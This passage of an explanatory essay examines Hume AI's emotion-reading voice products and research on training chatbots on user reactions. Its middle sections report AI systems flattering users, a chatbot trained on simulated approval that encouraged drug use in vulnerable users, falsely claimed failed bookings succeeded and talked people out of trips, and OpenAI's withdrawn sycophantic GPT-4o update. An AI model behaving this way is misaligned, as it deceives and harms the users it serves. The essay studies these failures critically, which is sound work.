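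Hume's position that its labels describe expressions fits this distinction well, but optimizing for well-being does not, because it requires treating expressions as evidence of how people feel. The ban would not prevent this in an ordinary consumer app, but it could apply to a tutor in a school or an assistant that employees have to use.

### EVI 3 and the voices people prefer, 2025

Hume described a different target for reinforcement learning in EVI 3, released in May 2025. In *Introducing EVI 3*, Cowen wrote that Hume had trained it "to identify and hone the preferred qualities of any human voice". According to *Announcing EVI 3 API*, the model first learned from trillions of tokens of text and then from millions of hours of speech. Hume also credits advances in "multimodal reward modeling" but does not say what the reward was. It says the reinforcement learning was meant to produce high-quality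 conversational speech in any voice, including one copied from a recording of 30 seconds or less.

Making a voice that listeners prefer is a sensible goal for a voice product, but such a voice can deliver flattery as easily as honest criticism. Customers can connect EVI 3 to another company's language model, such as Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. EVI 3 then starts each reply and the other model takes over as soon as it can, so much of the advice a user hears may come from a model that Hume didn't train.

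The technique Hume described is probably closer to ordinary learning from people's preferences, applied to speech, than to learning from users' laughs and sighs. Contrary Research's name for it, "reinforcement learning from human expression", suggests the latter, but neither of Hume's two announcements of EVI 3 uses that phrase. Contrary Research explains it as honing outputs based on the preferred qualities of a voice, which closely follows Cowen's sentence about EVI 3.

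Hume compared EVI 3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a blind test. Participants talked to each model for one to three minutes with the instruction "Get the AI to say something interesting". They rated each model on amusement, empathy, expressiveness, naturalness, audio quality, response speed and handling of interruptions, and EVI 3 had the higher average on all seven. In a second blind test, participants acted out one of nine emotions while asking something like "Can you tell what emotion is in my voice?" They rated EVI 3 better at recognizing eight of the nine emotions.

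In a third test, participants rated how well models acted out 30 emotions and speaking styles, including "sultry" and "pirate". EVI 3 got better ratings than GPT-4o, Gemini and a model from the company Sesame. Participants used Gemini and the Sesame model in those companies' own apps, so they presumably knew which model they were rating.

Cowen doesn't say in the text how many people took part. Speed may also have influenced the first comparison, since a quick reply may well make a speaker seem more natural and attentive. In Hume's tests from New York, EVI 3 took about 1.2 seconds to answer and GPT-4o about 2.6. The ratings cover voice quality, perceived emotion and, through amusement, perhaps a little momentary happiness. Nobody in the first test brought a problem of their own, so there was little chance to find out whether EVI 3 gave good help.

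### Benchmarks and ratings after Cowen's departure, 2026

In January 2026, Cowen and several of Hume's engineers moved to Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), citing Wired, reported that Hume would continue under Andrew Ettinger, an investor, and projected revenue of $100 million for the year. Hume now mainly offers data, tests and human ratings to other developers of voice AI. Hume AI's *Our Science* gives the goal as voice AI that "listens, speaks, and responds more appropriately", and mentions well-being only in a line about the philosopher David Hume.

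In July, Hume released Real World VoiceEQ, a benchmark for voice AI. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) report in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that they collected more than a million human ratings while developing the benchmark. The final version includes 785,679 ratings of synthetic speech and 48,053 of conversational agents.

For the second group, listeners judged how 15 agents responded to recorded users. Some users were hostile, urgent or hard to hear, and others said yes in a hesitant or frightened voice. The listeners rated whether the agent understood the tone, stayed composed and sounded natural. One measure was whether the agent would leave a hostile caller satisfied, but because the callers were recordings, the benchmark couldn't measure any change in their mood. It measures voice quality and the handling of perceived emotion, not well-being. Hume's own products are not among the speech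 generators and agents tested, so the benchmark doesn't show how good EVI is.

In one of its experiments, Ayllon and colleagues gave each agent the same scenarios as audio and as a plain transcript, to find out whether hearing the user led to better responses. In nine naturalistic scenarios, four of the 15 agents did better with audio, ten did worse and one was unchanged. In ten scripted scenarios, ten did better with audio and five did worse. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from audio in both sets, on a five-point scale, but nine agents did better with audio in one set and worse in the other. With so few scenarios, some of this variation is probably noise. Still, judging by Hume's earlier figures, the voice does seem to contain useful information, and many agents evidently don't use it reliably.

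AI models that judge speech had a similar weakness. The researchers compared the ratings of seven general-purpose speech models with those of human listeners. For expressive speech, the average correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when they excluded tests in which the text or instructions revealed the emotion. Rewarding an AI for users' reactions in millions of conversations requires an automatic judge, and one that relies mostly on wording may miss the disappointment in a polite "thank you". Hume's specialized measurement models might do better, but the comparison did not include them.

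Hume's solution is to ask people for ratings. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), its announcement of the benchmark on Hugging Face, Hume offers AI labs the same rating platform to collect preferences and improve their models through reinforcement learning. With Hume AI's *Human Feedback API*, developers can buy explicit ratings of a voice's naturalness, likability or trustworthiness. This is close to RLHF, which Cowen had predicted wouldn't scale. Participants can also rate helpfulness and engagement after live conversations. A developer who trained a chatbot on the engagement ratings would come close to a use that the Hume Initiative doesn't support, although rating a conversation as engaging is different from spending hours in an app.

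Hume still sells expression measurements. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* offers vocal measurements in 50 languages for guiding live responses and preparing training data. Late in 2026, the company introduced the Audio Decisions API with the slogan "One model, any question, straight from audio". If it works as advertised, a customer could ask about voice quality, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, or about perceived emotion, such as whether a caller sounds frustrated. Well-being would be much harder to judge from a recording.

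Hume AI's standard terms allow it to train its models on customers' data, so it may be able to learn from many conversations. But they bar customers from using the service with patient records or with data that EU privacy law classes as sensitive, including health data. A customer who wanted to check Hume's measurements against people's mental health would probably need a separate agreement.

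## What happened when AI was trained on users' reactions, 2023–2026

Without training results from Hume, the evidence about flattery and manipulation has to come from other developers and universities. Most of it concerns ratings and typed messages, so it is indirect evidence about training on vocal and facial expressions.

Ratings were the first user reactions to come under suspicion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied a public dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two replies. They described each pair with 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict people's picks. The regression was right on 71.3% of comparisons not used to fit it. Other things being equal, people tended to pick the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

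Two papers from November 2026 suggest that this pressure is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma's group had used. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that models imitate earlier in training. Both leaned towards sycophancy, but the preference data leaned further for only one model, OLMo 3. Ratings sometimes reward flattery, and how much harm this does depends on how strongly training optimizes for them.

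### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately optimized a model strongly for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made approved kinds of replies more likely and disapproved kinds less likely before the next round.

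Some users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them and even advising them on how to do it. Other users wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking or to question whether they should take the trip. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the drawbacks of smoking when users wondered whether to try it.

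These results follow partly from the design, because the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward bad behavior. They call the smoking scenario unrealistic themselves. A more informative experiment made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to pick them out from hints in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A little algebra shows why such a small group is enough. If a share *p* of users is gameable, the average reward is

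*p* *R*_g(*a*) + (1 − *p*) *R*_o(*b*),

where *a* is how the chatbot treats gameable users, *b* is how it treats the others, and *R*_g and *R*_o are the rewards that each group gives in return. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can choose *a* and *b* separately, and the best *a* is the same whether *p* is 50% or 2%. A smaller group only gives it fewer examples to learn from. A system with Hume's measurements of hesitation and distress would presumably find it easier to tell the groups apart.

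Harm to 2% of users would hardly change the average. The Hume Initiative wants the largest low-risk apps to track 2,000 users, of whom about 40 would belong to such a group. If each of them ended up one standard deviation worse off, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than the standard error of a comparison that size. In the experiment, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users also scored about the same as the original model on ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

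Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked people out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This is poor evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. But it does show that a model can use the language of well-being fluently after training that rewarded something else, which bears directly on Cowen's hope for an AI that reasons about well-being.

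No real people took part, and a simulated thumbs-up is a very different signal from a vocal expression such as a sigh. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation better or worse. Similar behavior appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

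### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI used a comparable signal from real people in April 2025. It trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For an update to its GPT-4o model, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

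Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users. But the A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on them, so they could not catch the fault that the training had introduced.

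OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Its later account is more cautious about the cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. It did not publish the effect of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. This goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI found the signal often useful and a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong.

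The incident is closer to Cowen's proposal than the simulation is, because the users were real. But a thumbs-up is a deliberate rating, not implicit feedback. Someone might click thumbs-up on a compliment and still sound bored by it, but nobody knows whether users' voices would have revealed the flattery in this case.

### Where implicit feedback worked

Models have also learned useful things from typed reactions. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), people played a game in which they described several abstract shapes and a model had to select them from a larger set. Afterward, the model reread each conversation and used the player's next message, such as a correction or a rephrased hint, to judge whether its previous move had been right. It was then trained on those judgments. Over thousands of exchanges with live players, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to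 82%, without any outside labels. Each game had a correct set of shapes, so success could be checked independently, and the model could not win just by pleasing the player. The researchers deliberately chose a narrow task so they could get a measurable effect without an enormous amount of data.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) offers a more general way to learn from what users type next. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the model's reply and *o* the user's follow-up message. For each word or word fragment *y*_i in the reply, the method computes

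log π(*y*_i | *x*, *o*, *y*_<i) − log π(*y*_i | *x*, *y*_<i),

where π is the probability the model gives to *y*_i and *y*_<i is the part of the reply before it. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. With the complaint in view, the model considers the paragraph's words less likely, so the difference is negative and training discourages them. This uses more of the information in a reaction than a score for annoyance would, because the complaint tells the model what to fix. It offers less protection when the user is wrong. If someone answers a fair criticism of their cover letter with "that's too harsh", the same calculation could discourage the criticism.

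*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) is the text-only work closest to Cowen's idea. It scored each chatbot message by whether the user responded, how long the response was, and whether software found positive sentiment or joy in it. Human evaluators judged the chatbots trained this way better than the original. Training for longer conversations made the chatbots' messages more controversial or unfriendly, while training for positive reactions made them less so. This supports Cowen's view that emotion is a better target than engagement. However, the evaluators judged the quality of the messages and could not tell whether users had benefited from them.

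### Whether people benefit from chatbots they like

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how much people liked a chatbot that gave advice about personal conflicts with its other effects on them. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On a set of posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

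The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical model, over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model trusted it more, felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across this experiment and two others, which used imagined conflicts and had 1,605 participants, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher.

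Ratings taken at the end of a conversation would therefore have rewarded the worse adviser. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, whose reaction never enters the reward because they aren't part of the conversation. Cowen wants AI to consider everyone's well-being, but a microphone mostly picks up the user. The experiments had no neutral adviser to compare with the approving and disapproving ones, and they measured what people intended to do right afterward, not what became of their friendships.

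In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-like style did not change people's judgments of the conflict, so the harm came from what the model said. But training a model to sound warm can change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models on answers rewritten to be warmer. The rewriting instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend while keeping every fact the same. Even so, the published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm models, with the largest increases when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs,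 according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

That study did not use people's reactions as a reward, so it does not test Cowen's method. But it does suggest how the method could go wrong without any manipulation. If people sound happier when talking to a warm chatbot, the reward will favor warmth, which may also bring errors.

Two four-week randomized trials come closer to measuring well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional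 dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

The lack of an effect from voice matters for Hume. Software rated the engaging voice as happier and more positive than the neutral one, and people made more small talk with it, but it did not reliably lead to more emotional conversations. Fang and colleagues also found, by an automated count, that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, against 3% for text. The revised abstract's report of no significant effects is a safer reading than the paper's discussion, which describes some benefits of voice at average levels of use.

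People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of voices, because the researchers did not assign how long anyone talked, and people who are becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot more. It is still a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave the clearest test of whether momentary happiness tracks well-being. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, changed how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction *v* in these numbers that corresponds to joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest, and shifted the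 model's internal state *h* along it:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*.

The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by varying λ. At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They also randomized whether people talked about emotional matters or politics.

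On scales of 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They also felt 2.5 points more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking versions. The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. A developer who collected reactions only at the first session would have overestimated the later difference nearly threefold.

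Attachment persisted even as the appeal faded. People with relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month, even as they felt less understood. They also became more interested in having AI companions in the future. The moderately warm version, at λ = 0.5, had the strongest effects. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to about λ = 0.28.

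At the end of the month, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being showed no benefit. The difference in emotional health between users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but this may be only because they missed some benefit of the political conversations.

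Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These estimates are less reliable than the averages because they rest on one-sided tests and on each person's trend in a few ratings.

The trial did not train any AI on people's reactions, and participants reported their own moods instead of having software infer them. A month of short conversations may also be too little for larger benefits or harms to appear, and none of the questionnaires directly measured life satisfaction, which is part of Cowen's target. Still, the trial used random assignment and measured both happiness and something close to well-being in the same people. It found that a chatbot raised their happiness without changing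 the measure close to well-being.

beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a preregistered 2026 study in which a randomly chosen peer did more to reduce loneliness over time than a highly supportive chatbot.

### Cowen's reply

Cowen agrees with the critics about short-term rewards. On episode 843 of the podcast Intelligent Machines, he warned that systems optimized for positive signals, such as a user's satisfaction in the moment, can become sycophantic. He wants AI to maximize long-term well-being instead, and to act as though people's feelings matter without having feelings of its own. The source for this is TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*, an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of the episode that only outlines his reasoning.

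The reply fits the GPT-4o incident well, since OpenAI reached the same diagnosis and proposed a similar remedy. It would also address the chatbot that lied about bookings, because a traveler without a ticket will eventually be unhappy. The chatbot that talked people out of their trips is harder to address, because they never learn that the booking failed and have nothing to be unhappy about later. Cheng's experiment raises a similar problem, because a user who loses a friend may later regret following the chatbot's advice, but may also stay convinced of being right and feel fine.

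Drug use would presumably harm the well-being of the gameable 2% of users eventually. A long-term target would reflect this harm only if developers followed up with the people most at risk, who may be the hardest to reach.

Kirk's results pose the biggest problem for Cowen's proposal. If a warm and a cold chatbot leave people equally healthy after a month, training on the long-term measure won't favor either. A reward that adds the present score to a later one, as in the cover-letter example, will then favor the warm chatbot because it improves mood, however much weight the later score gets, and users will grow more attached to it. To avoid this, a developer would have to leave momentary happiness out of the reward or penalize dependence. Either would substantially change a proposal built on reading people's reactions as they talk.

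Measuring long-term effects is also slow. The trial needed 2,028 people and four weeks to compare five settings of a single trait, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts many behaviors at once. Cowen argued on the podcast that blanket bans on emotion recognition could prevent researchers from finding out whether AI helps or harms people. Kirk and colleagues investigated this question without emotion recognition, by asking people how they were doing before and after.
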